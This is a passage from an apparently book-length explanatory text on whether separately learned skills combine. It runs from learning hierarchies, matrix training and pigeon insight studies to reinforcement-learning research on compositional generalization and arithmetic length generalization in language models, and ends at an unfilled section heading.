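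His measure was the number of supporting cases divided by the total of supporting and contradicting cases, here 90 ÷ 94, or 0.96. He accepted values of 0.90 or higher. But if we swap the two skills, the result is 90 ÷ 96, or 0.94, so the opposite order also passes. Most of these children can do both or neither, and they count as support whichever skill comes first.

Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, found the same problem with real pupils. They split whole-number addition into 33 skills. They gave 111 children a test in the expected order and another 111 a test with the questions shuffled within the easier half and within the harder half. The average values were 0.97 for the ordered test and 0.96 for the shuffled one.

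In 1973 Richard White also criticized the studies' small samples, loose rules for splitting up a task, lack of a significance test and neglect of measurement error. Because of that neglect, a child who knew the lower skill but made a mistake on the test counted as evidence against the hierarchy. White's strictest remedy was to teach the subskills in every possible order, with a different group for each order. That takes 24 groups for four subskills and more than 3.6 million for ten, so for longer lists he recommended Gagné's design with a proper statistical test. White and Gagné soon concluded in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies* that, because of newer studies, the question of validity was "virtually at an end".

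Gagné's measure shows only whether the lower skills are needed for the higher one. It leaves out children who pass the lower skill and fail the higher one, and they matter most for testing whether separately taught skills combine.

Gagné's explanation for failures also made the theory hard to refute. One of his students drew up a hierarchy for teaching fourth-graders to predict the weather from a chart, and the children learned little from it. Gagné decided it wasn't a true learning hierarchy because it listed facts to know instead of things to do. He may have been right, but a defender can say something similar about any hierarchy that fails, just as Skinner's defenders could say the steps were too big.

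### Colors and objects on a grid

*Matrix training* directly tests whether learners can recombine what they have been taught. The teacher puts one set of words along the top of a grid and another down the side, teaches some of the combinations, and tests the learner on the rest.

| | Cup | Ball | Car | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Diagonal | Overlap | Test | Test |
| **Blue** | Test | Diagonal | Overlap | Test |
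| **Green** | Test | Test | Diagonal | Overlap |
| **Yellow** | Test | Test | Test | Diagonal |

A teacher who teaches only the diagonal covers four combinations and leaves twelve to test. Teaching the three overlapping cells as well brings the total taught to seven and leaves nine to test.

The extra cells matter if the words are new. A child who has learned only the diagonal might think that "red" is the name of the cup's shape and "cup" the name of its color, or that "red cup" is one long word. Any of these would give the right answer on all four taught items. Once the child has also learned "red ball", they can see that "red" stays the same when the object changes. A child who already knows the color and object words separately only has to learn from the diagonal how to join them.

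The method goes back to the psychologist Erwin Esper, who in 1925 taught adults invented names for shapes in different colors. One part of each name stood for the color and the other for the shape. Esper left two of the sixteen combinations out of the training, and people usually named those correctly too. Each color and each shape had appeared in several of the fourteen combinations he taught.

Since then, teachers have used matrix training mostly with children who have trouble learning language. *Systematic Review of Matrix Training for Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Curiel, Axe and colleagues, 2020) found 12 studies with only 29 participants in all. *A systematic review of the matrix training literature* (Kemmerer, Vladescu and colleagues, 2021) found 40 studies published between 1970 and 2020, but the experimenters had built their grids so differently that it is hard to give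 one overall success rate.

Two small experiments used grids that paired nouns with verbs, and taught only the combinations on the diagonal, such as "cat jumping". The eight participants, all autistic, already knew the individual words. After the training, seven could produce untaught combinations from the same grid, and six could also produce combinations from a second grid, where they had learned none.

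*Improving oral sentence production in children with cochlear implants* reports that diagonal training also worked with these children. However, the sentences overlapped somewhat because they shared an object, and the paper notes that the children's earlier vocabulary may have helped. Overlap therefore doesn't seem essential when the parts are familiar, though these groups are too small to show how much it would help.

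The new combinations don't always last. In *Using matrix training to promote recombinative generalization by children* (2025), four autistic children in China all named untaught combinations after training, but two of them were less accurate four or eight weeks later. Those two had also become less accurate at naming taught combinations, as we would expect if both abilities depended on the same component skills.

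### Pigeons with a box and a banana

In 1917 the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported an experiment in which he had hung a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees and left a crate a few feet away. After many failed jumps, one of them paced about, suddenly pushed the crate toward the banana, climbed up and tore the banana down. Köhler took this as evidence of insight, though nobody knew what the chimpanzees had already learned about crates.

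Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave the same problem to pigeons whose training they controlled. They used shaping to teach the birds to push a cardboard box toward a green spot placed anywhere along the wall. Separately, they taught the birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small model banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box was away from it, and there was no green spot.

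| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To push toward a spot, to climb and peck, and not to jump or fly at the banana | 4 | All solved the problem, three of them in under two minutes |
| The same, but with jumping and flying left alone | 1 | Jumped and flew at first, then solved it after about seven minutes |
| To push in no particular direction, and to climb and peck | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
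| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To peck, but not to climb | 2 | Failed even with the box already under the banana |

The fourth successful bird took 24 minutes, but it solved the problem within four minutes of when the experimenters dimmed some very bright filming lights.

The successful birds first looked back and forth between the box and the banana, then suddenly began to push the box toward the banana, correcting its course on the way. They had never received food for pushing the box when the banana was there, so the combination was new. It also depended on specific training, since control birds that had learned to push without a target did worse than birds that had learned to push toward one.

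Epstein and colleagues explained most of the performance by reinforcement. The birds stopped reaching for the banana because reaching had not been rewarded, so they turned to the box. Pushing the box put it under the banana, which was the signal to climb. This is chaining, except that the bird produced the signal itself and no trainer had linked pushing to climbing.

The explanation was weakest on why the birds pushed toward the banana, when they had learned to push toward a green spot. Birds that had never learned to peck the banana didn't push toward it until they were taught to peck it. Reward had evidently made the banana important to them, but Epstein and colleagues admitted that it was still unclear why the birds pushed toward it.

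*The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) reports a longer solution by a bird that had separately learned to open a door, push a box, climb and peck. When a banana was out of reach and the box was behind the door, the bird quickly combined all four skills.

Epstein and colleagues argued that their birds met Köhler's criteria for insight, because the solutions were sudden, direct and continuous. But a bird could meet all three criteria without understanding what the box was for. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, repeated the basic result, then gave two birds a choice between a box with a flat top and one with a funnel and blunt spikes on top, which a pigeon couldn't stand on. The birds had learned to push both boxes equally well.

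A bird that understood why it was pushing should have ignored the spiky box. One bird pushed both boxes around for about ten minutes in each of two tests and never reached the banana, although it had solved the problem with a single box. The other bird reached the banana in all three tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but pushed both boxes around with little direction. When only the flat box was present, the same bird reached the banana in 24 seconds.

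The birds had practiced standing on a different box, so they may not have known which of the new ones would hold them. Even so, a second box with the same history of reward disrupted the solution. This result fits Epstein's account better than Köhler's. The birds could combine two skills in a new way, but apparently only when the situation prompted each skill at the right time.

### Whether fluent skills combine by themselves

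Kent Johnson, founder of Morningside Academy, a school in Seattle, and Joe Layng argued in 1992 that pupils will often combine skills without being taught to, as long as each skill is *fluent*, meaning fast as well as accurate. Morningside pupils therefore practiced component skills against the clock. The claim about fluency is plausible for long calculations, because a pupil who has to stop and work out 7 × 8 may forget what the answer was for.

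Timed practice also gives pupils more practice, and usually more reinforcement. To show that speed itself matters, an experimenter has to compare pupils who give the same number of correct answers at different speeds. Doughty, Chase and O'Shields reviewed the research in 2004 and found few experiments with adequate controls of this kind, so a separate benefit of speed remained unproven.

Heavy practice on one skill can even make it harder to combine with others. One of Cook and Fowler's pigeons failed its first test because it pushed the box almost without stopping for 20 minutes. The box was often near the banana, but the bird didn't climb onto it. In training, food had come the moment the box reached the target, so the bird had never had to stop pushing on its own. To teach it when to stop, Cook and Fowler delayed the food by two seconds and no longer rewarded pushes when there was no target.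 After six more sessions, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds.

### The order in which people learn the parts

Much of the work on programmed instruction found that shuffling the frames did little harm. Order seems to matter more when the test consists of new combinations. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, had people learn a set of rules from examples and then respond to combinations they hadn't seen. One feature of a picture determined how far across a correct location was, and another determined how far up. Someone who had worked out both rules could place a picture with any pair of features.

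People did better on new combinations when related examples were grouped in blocks than when all the examples were mixed. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, 47 of 58 people did well after blocked practice. When a block varies one feature and keeps the other the same, the learner can see what the varied feature does, as when "red ball" follows "red cup" on the grid. Mixed practice works better in tasks with no simple rule, where learners have to remember each case.

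The order of the parts also made a large difference in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*. People had to work out how one object changed the size of another. The rule multiplied the size by the object's number of stripes and then subtracted its number of spots, so an object with two stripes and one spot would turn a size of 3 into 5. Some people learned about the stripes before meeting the full rule, while others went through the same two stages in reverse. On new pairs of objects, 44.7 percent of answers from those who began with the stripes fitted the rule, still less than half, compared with 22.6 percent from the others.

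*Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* provides evidence that a good order can help learners combine the parts, not just learn them. People learned a set of relations and then had to infer new ones, as the animals did when they had to choose between B and D. Those who learned the relations progressively made substantially better inferences than those who learned them in random order, though both groups remembered the taught relations about equally well.

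### Practice at combining

In a 1977 review of research on behavior therapy and teaching, Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer complained that experimenters usually trained a behavior and then hoped it would generalize. They called this "train and hope" and advised planning for generalization from the start. Their suggestions included teaching enough different examples, varying the training conditions, and reinforcing generalization when it occurs. They were mainly concerned with whether behavior carries over to new places, people and times, but the same advice applies to new combinations of skills.

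Two of the eight autistic learners who practiced only the diagonal needed this kind of help. One, a boy who used a speech-generating device, could recombine words within the first grid but not the second. After training on three more grids, he got the second one right too. The other child also succeeded after training on several grids. Both had known the individual words from the beginning, so vocabulary can't explain the change. They may have needed the extra grids to learn that any noun can go with any verb.

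Learners probably need less of this practice when they can see from the task what to do next. A pigeon that has pushed the box under the banana can see the arrangement in which it has learned to climb. Learners working on Gagné's number series had no such cue for which subskill to use next, and the two who already had all nine subskills still needed directions.

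## Whether separately rewarded skills combine in language models

Researchers can copy a language model and reward each copy for something different, a comparison Gagné could not make with a single pupil. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a model rewarded for single operations can then carry out a sequence of them.

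The tasks involve data structures, which are ways programs organize information. The simplest is an array, a list whose positions are numbered from 0. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence task might follow that insertion with two more operations, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1. The list becomes [2, 4, 3] and then [2, 5, 4, 3], and the model earns a reward only if the final list is right. The other four structures (binary search trees, heaps, hash maps and Bloom filters) have their own rules for inserting and deleting.

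He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for 30 updates each. One was rewarded only for single operations and the other only for sequences. Each structure started with 5 to 10 items, and each sequence had as many operations as there were items. The tests went up to 30 items.

Rewarding single operations often made the model better at them but barely helped with sequences. Rewarding sequences made the model much better at sequences, and about as good at single operations as the copy that had practiced only those. Two models from other families, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same asymmetry, though the only sequences He and colleagues gave them mixed insertions and deletions. Qwen also showed it in a small trial where it had to turn a request into one or more commands for other software.

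Both copies had the same number of updates, but the one trained on sequences got more practice because every sequence contains several operations. The extra practice may explain why rewarding sequences helped with single operations, but not why a model that had become good at single operations still failed when it had to do several in a row.

### Repeating, switching and merging

He and colleagues sort the sequences into three levels, each with a difficulty that the one before lacks.

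| Level | Task | Added difficulty | After reward for single skills | After reward for whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated skill | Several insertions | Staying correct for longer | Slightly better | Clearly better |
| Switching skills | Insertions and deletions in random order | Applying one skill to the result of another | Little or no better | Clearly better |
| Branching and merging | Building a segment tree | Going back to earlier results | Little better, and soon close to zero | Much better, but falling steeply with length |

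A segment tree stores summaries of parts of a list. To build one for [3, 1, 4, 2], the model splits the list into [3, 1] and [4, 2], and then into single numbers. If the summaries are just totals, it adds 3 and 1 to get 4, adds 4 and 2 to get 6, and adds those totals to get 10. The last step requires the first total, which the model computed before starting on the right half. In the actual task, each summary had four parts, including the largest total of any run of neighboring numbers.

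The segment tree produced the widest gap between the two copies, but it is a weak test of rewarding the parts. Even the untrained model was nearly perfect at the separate skills, such as splitting a list or merging two summaries, so most groups of sampled answers would have been entirely correct and given GRPO no training signal. The result does show that a model can be nearly perfect at every part of a task and still fail at the whole.

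The copy rewarded for sequences had the advantage of being tested on the same operations, in the same kind of random order, as in its training, so its success on 30 operations mainly shows that it could generalize to longer sequences. He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. This worked well on problems of the lengths used in training but much worse on longer ones, where reward-based training did better. When a task needed a skill absent from training, such as splitting points along two dimensions, rewarding sequences of the familiar skills helped only a little.

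### Unfamiliar situations in the middle of a sequence

He and colleagues explain the failure of single-operation training with a bound on how often a model will get a whole sequence wrong:

P(wrong final answer) ≤ *C* × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it trained on. *C* measures how well that training covers the situations in a sequence. Each situation's ratio is the average number of times it comes up in a sequence without mistakes, divided by its share of the single-operation training. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

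If each situation is as common in training as in the sequences, *C* equals the number of steps. Errors then compound across steps, and a model with a 1 percent error rate would fail at most 10 percent of ten-step sequences.

Suppose one situation comes up in every sequence but in only one of every thousand training problems. A model that always got it wrong could have a training error rate of just 0.1 percent and still fail every sequence. Switching between skills can produce such situations, because a deletion may leave a structure that rarely appears as the starting point of an insertion problem. Branching is a worse problem, because when two halves of a list both still need work, the model has to choose which to do first, and single-operation training never includes that choice. Even perfect accuracy on single operations therefore doesn't guarantee success on sequences that branch.

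A model that does well on sequences should also do well on single operations. The first step of a sequence is a single operation, so if a mistake there always makes the final answer wrong, a model that gets 90 percent of sequences right must get at least 90 percent of first steps right.

The argument shows why skill at single operations doesn't guarantee skill at sequences. It sets only an upper limit on failure, so it doesn't predict that a model will fail. A model that had learned a general rule for insertion would handle an unfamiliar list as well as a familiar one.

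### String functions with meaningless names

All of these models had probably read about arrays and trees in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reduced this problem by writing 25 functions that change a string of characters and giving them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring characters, and func_15 puts each character in brackets.

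| Problem | After the inner function | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| func_16("aab") | (only one function) | ab |
| func_15(func_16("aab")) | ab | «a»«b» |
| func_16(func_15("aab")) | «a»«a»«b» | «a»«a»«b» |

In the last problem, the brackets separate the two a's, so func_16 removes nothing. A model that computes each function perfectly on its own can still get the answer wrong by applying them in the wrong order or stopping after one.

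Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems that each used one function, and it could see the function's definition. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions and trained the model on them with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorize what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the definitions stayed hidden and the model earned a reward only for the right final string. They also divided the functions into two groups, used one group in the second stage, and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other.

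A model rewarded for single functions reached about 90 percent on them, but stayed below 25 percent on combinations of two and close to zero on combinations of three or more. Rewarding combinations of two had a very different effect. The comparison below includes rejection fine-tuning, the simple method Tsilivis and colleagues analyzed, which trains a model on its own correct answers.

| Second-stage training | Two functions, percent correct | Three functions, percent correct |
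|---|---|---|
| Reward for single functions | Under 25 | Near 0 |
| Reward for combinations of two | 64 | 27 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on combinations of two | 15 | At most 2.6 |

When the model was rewarded for combining two functions, its accuracy on combinations of four also rose, from 1 percent to about 15. Solving four after practicing two is partly length generalization, which Park, Kaur and Arora say in *How does RL induce skill composition?* is often conflated with composition. The 64 percent accuracy on two functions doesn't depend on length generalization, because those problems were no longer than the ones in training. The model had also never earned a reward for combining the functions in them. This result is good evidence against the prediction that reward improves only the combinations a learner has practiced.

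The kind of mistake also changed. Yuan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. After training that rewarded single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function. After training that rewarded combinations of two, no answers did this, and the most common mistake was carrying out one of the functions incorrectly. The length of the strings that reach the second or third function may partly explain these errors, since doubling or bracketing makes them longer than the 3 to 10 characters of the first stage. Such strings would be unfamiliar intermediate situations like the ones He and colleagues describe.

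The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned two-number puzzles by rejection fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. Reward for single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and reward for a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35 percent, though the model was never rewarded on Countdown. A model with the same string training but no Countdown practice failed completely. The model seems to have learned something general about working through a problem in stages, but it needed to learn the basic Countdown skills before it could apply this to the puzzle.

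### Combining methods in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues designed their functions to fit together, but in real mathematics two methods may need adjustment before they combine. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of mathematical skills, with one kind of problem for each skill, and then tested it on problems that needed both.

In one pair, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

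- *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 = (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1)
- *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4 = (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4)

Rewarding the model on separate skills often worked very well. It raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 points, from 13 percent. On problems that combined two of the skills, accuracy rose by only about six points or less for most pairs. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills with a related one.

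Some pairs did not fairly test whether the model could combine skills. The model scored only 22 percent on one of the separate skills, matching patterns of letters, so it had not mastered a skill it was supposed to combine. The combined problems also required more than applying each skill in turn, because Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that could be solved that way. Seeing that whole-number division has a counterpart for polynomials, for example, arguably requires a new rule, and Fu and Liu's definition of compositional generalization would exclude problems that need one.

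Yuan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Sun and colleagues contrast their models with mathematicians, who readily combine what they have learned. But Gagné's learners also had to be told how to combine their subskills.

If a model needs rewards for combining skills, it needs problems that require combining them. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) made such problems by joining existing ones. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 2 + 5 = 7. The second asks for a simplified algebraic expression that contains the number 1. Xu and colleagues call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y, and add that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem before it can start on the second, and because Y equals 1, the final answer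 is the same as the second problem's original answer.

Joining problems also eases a shortage of useful training problems. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share that the model answered correctly in every sample rose past 50 percent within 50 updates and settled at around 75 percent. That left only about 3,000 problems useful for GRPO, which learns from a problem only when the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. Joined problems are harder, so more of them still produce this mixture.

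The table gives the average percentage correct on four sets of ordinary competition problems.

| Model | Reward on original problems | Reward on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.1 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 25.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 15.5 | 29.8 |

The last gain is probably inflated, since the largest model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one after ordinary training. Training the smallest model on single problems, then pairs, then triples raised its average to 26.3 percent.

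These gains are useful, but they don't show that the models became better at combining skills. The tests used ordinary problems, and harder training problems might have helped just as much without being joined. The joined pairs in this table also came from a set of about 199,000, much larger than the original set of 12,000. With a set of 12,000 joined pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 18.8 percent.

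One result from the same work suggests that rewarding separate problems can help with joined ones. Xu and colleagues compared a small model with a version that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The further training raised accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 points on joined pairs. Some of the gain on pairs is expected, because a model that improves on single problems is more likely to get both halves of a pair right. If the two halves behaved like independent problems of equal difficulty, this would explain at most about 4.5 points. The rest may reflect a better ability to carry a result forward, although the model's ordinary training had probably included many multi-step problems.

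### Does reward teach anything new?

Reward might improve a model's ability to combine skills by teaching it a new procedure or by making it use one it already had. Researchers often try to distinguish the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reward mostly makes models use procedures they already had. Their evidence, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is that the lead of reward-trained models over their starting models shrinks as *k* grows, because the starting models also find the answers given enough attempts.

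A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. The table applies this to two made-up problems.

| Problem | *p* | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before reward | 10% | 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| A, after reward | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B, before reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
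| B, after reward | 2% | 2% | 28% | 73% |

The lead disappears on problem A, as it nearly did with ten attempts in Fu and Liu's experiment, and grows on problem B. Yuan and colleagues replied that benchmarks full of problems like A leave little for a model to learn from reward, and that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide gains on the hard ones. In their own results, the lead shrank with more attempts on problems with one or two functions. On problems with five functions, it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

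Wu and colleagues make the related argument that a model learning from its own answers can't reinforce an answer it never gives. This is true of any single update, but a model can first improve on easier problems and then begin to solve ones it couldn't solve before.

### Choosing between known methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reward mainly selected and improved methods the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around so that 7 + 10 = 6. They also replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result from a starting number, and in others the starting number from the result.

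Suppose that, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 3 to an unknown number and then adding 1 gives 3. The model can work backward by undoing each step, so 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 3 = 10, or work forward by writing *x* + 3 + 1 = 3 and solving for *x*. Backward reasoning suits problems like this one, while forward reasoning suits those that give the starting number.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the model worked solutions of two to five steps that used one method or both, and then trained it with reward. The table shows the percentage correct on problems with six to nine steps.

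| Methods in the worked solutions | Before reward | After reward on 2 to 5 steps | After reward on 6 to 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model trained on both methods at first chose between them more or less at random. With reward, it learned within about 40 updates which method suited which problem. Reward also improved the backward-only model's existing method, raising its score from 38.9 to 96 percent on the longer problems with an unknown starting number, which suit working backward. But the forward-only model stayed at about 11 percent on those problems and never learned to work backward.

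Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained problems together, so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. One model had seen worked examples with two parts, and another had seen only single problems. Both were then trained with reward on chains of three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second didn't improve, although it had learned the separate skills. The researchers conclude that reward can extend an ability to combine skills but doesn't create it, and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

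### Shortcuts that the model put together itself

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen before any reward. Its training text consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. In one set of rules, "nd" can shrink to "q", "iq" to "s", and "qs" to "a". The text applied one rule at a time, sometimes shrinking a string and sometimes expanding it. In the reward stage, the model had to reduce a string to a single letter:

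ndiq → qiq → qs → a

A model can shorten a one-rule-at-a-time solution in two ways. It can apply two separate rules at once, turning "ndiq" directly into "qs". It can also merge two successive rules, "nd" to "q" and "qs" to "a", into a single rule, "nds" to "a". The training text contained neither kind of shortcut. The model needed them on harder problems, where applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens it could write.

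The starting model solved 14 of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, but none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The starting model might still have been able to solve them on rare occasions, since a success rate of one in 100,000 would probably have produced the same result. But its failure in so many attempts makes it hard to argue that reward only made the model more likely to produce solutions it was already finding.

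The order of events also suggests that the model built its shortcuts gradually. It first improved at applying single rules. Merged rules became common after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 updates they outnumbered single rules. By the end, most of the merged rules it used were ones it had used before.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. To see why, suppose two of four answers are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one right answer, where it happened to do no harm, and in both wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning copies each right answer in full, including the shortcut. GRPO in effect compares how common the shortcut is in right and wrong answers. Here it appears in half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, so GRPO makes it less likely.

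Shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They developed when the pretraining text often showed a string shrinking several times in a row. In one comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the share of shrinking steps about the same but made fewer of them consecutive, and the model developed few shortcuts. Even in pretraining, practice at single steps was not enough, and the model needed to see steps in sequence.

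They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using made-up names for the operations and a limit of 128 tokens. Supervised examples taught the model to simplify one step at a time. They then tested it on four levels of problems that were too long for that method, with 40 problems at each level. After reward training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts per problem, and every step in its successful solutions was valid. Before reward training, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

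The model applied some shortcuts to cases that training had never required. XOR gives 1 only if its two inputs differ, so "Y XOR Y" is always 0. In training, the model learned to reduce "X XOR (Y XOR Y)" to X in one step. It then also reduced "X OR (Y XOR Y)" to X in seven of the nine test circuits where this applied. But it never reduced "(X AND Y) OR X" to X in eleven opportunities. That simplification is equally valid, but it doesn't involve a part that is always 0 or always 1.

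Whether these shortcuts are new depends partly on the definition of "new". Abdulsalam and colleagues say pretraining supplies the ingredients and reward builds the procedures. Krishnamurthy and colleagues might say the same change improves an existing method, since each shortcut consists of known steps. Yue's argument is harder to fit with the results, because the starting model did not find the complete solutions even with many more attempts.

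### What the model has to do before reward can help

Yuan and Krishnamurthy could both be right if reward strengthens a combination only when the model sometimes produces it. If a model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, only about 0.16 percent of its groups of 16 answers will contain a right one to reinforce. Suppes's proof similarly required that the learner have some chance of trying every response.

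Yuan's model probably met this condition. Rejection fine-tuning on two functions reached 15 percent and improved little after the first round, so the model must have been solving some of these problems early on. Its training data also included a lot of computer code, where one function often appears inside another. Krishnamurthy's model was much smaller, and without two-part examples it may hardly ever have completed a chain of three to five parts.

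This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differed in what they rewarded. Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of two parts, the shortest possible, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three. The second model may have lacked easy problems rather than worked examples. Rewarding it for solving two-part problems, without showing it any solutions, would help show which it lacked.

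The letter-rewriting results fit the condition only if it applies to easier problems. The starting model never solved the two hardest levels, which training didn't include. But 60 percent of the training problems had solutions within the limit, and the model could already solve some of those. The model didn't have to produce the hardest combinations at the start as long as reward could begin with simpler ones, just as Skinner's dog didn't have to touch the handle on its first try.

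Producing combinations is not enough for a model to learn to combine skills well. In He and colleagues' single-operation training, the model could not earn a reward for a sequence, even if it could already complete some. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on correct combinations of string functions, but the model learned far less from them than it did with GRPO. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which seems to account for much of the difference.

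Reward also does not have to cover every combination. Yuan's model improved on pairs of functions it had never practiced together, much as children in matrix training learn to name combinations outside the trained diagonal. In both cases, the learner had practiced the parts and been rewarded for combining other parts in the same way.

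## Arithmetic on problems longer than those in training

Column addition is a good test of whether a model can extend a skill to longer problems, because one small rule, Suppes's table of 200 entries, works for numbers of any length. A model could memorize only a tiny fraction of the sums, since there are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. If it adds ten-digit numbers correctly but fails on twenty-digit ones, either it learned something other than the rule or it doesn't apply the rule reliably to longer problems.

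### How a transformer handles a carry

A child who adds column by column has to remember whether there is a carry. A transformer has no built-in place to keep this information. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through the same number of layers, however long the sum is. In each layer, every position can draw on the positions before it through a mechanism called attention.

Addition is awkward in the usual notation because the model has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, and that digit can depend on the rightmost column. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. In the second sum, the model must work out a carry through all four columns before it writes anything.

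Writing the digits in reverse order, ones first, removes most of this difficulty. In 47 + 15, the model first writes 2, the ones digit of 7 + 5. The 7, 5 and 2 are enough to show that there is a carry, and the model can look back at them when it writes the tens digit. The written answer then stores the state, much as the previous response did for Suppes's learner. Writing out intermediate steps helps in a similar way, as it did with parity, because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers and leaves a result it can use later.

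The model also has to find the right pair of digits. Attention by itself ignores order, so developers usually give each token a code for its position. A model trained on short sums may never have used the codes for later positions. Some researchers give digits with the same place value the same code, while others put matching labels next to those digits.

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers combined these aids in many ways. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, report that the resulting models handled problems two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. An older network, the Neural GPU, trained on 20-digit binary numbers and then worked on random ones with 2,000 digits. But only a few random starting points led to this result, and every trained version failed on some short, highly regular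 problems.

### A model that had practiced every step

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so its training covered every step that a three-digit sum requires.

The model got 92 percent of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, it got 0.08 percent right. If the model had been applying the rule with a constant error rate per digit, one more digit should have lowered its accuracy only to about 89 percent. Position codes designed around place value raised the share of correct characters but produced almost no correct answers.

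Real three-digit sums caused further problems. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, depending on the carry. The model had apparently learned to use that position to mark a carry, and it favored 0 or 1 there even when the correct digit was 5. Shintani added training examples that addressed these problems one at a time.

| Problem | Test | Correct without the targeted examples (percent) | Correct with them (percent) |
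|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar layout | Small sums with extra zeros | 0.08 | 44.3 |
| Hundreds digit used to mark a carry | Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| Right upper digits with wrong lower digits | Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| Wrong tens digit | Three-digit sums with a carry into the thousands | 66.4 | 82.2 |

Each repair exposed another error, although the rows don't form a continuous series. The last two start from models that already had other repairs, and the last one also uses a larger model.

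Suppes's learner would have passed all these tests, because it receives the two digits in each column and treats every column alike. The transformer had to learn that the columns are alike, and it could get the two-digit sums right without learning this. Testing it on randomly withheld two-digit sums wouldn't have revealed the problem. Shintani found that a program that only looks up single-column steps gets all of those sums right.

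### Practicing related tasks at greater length

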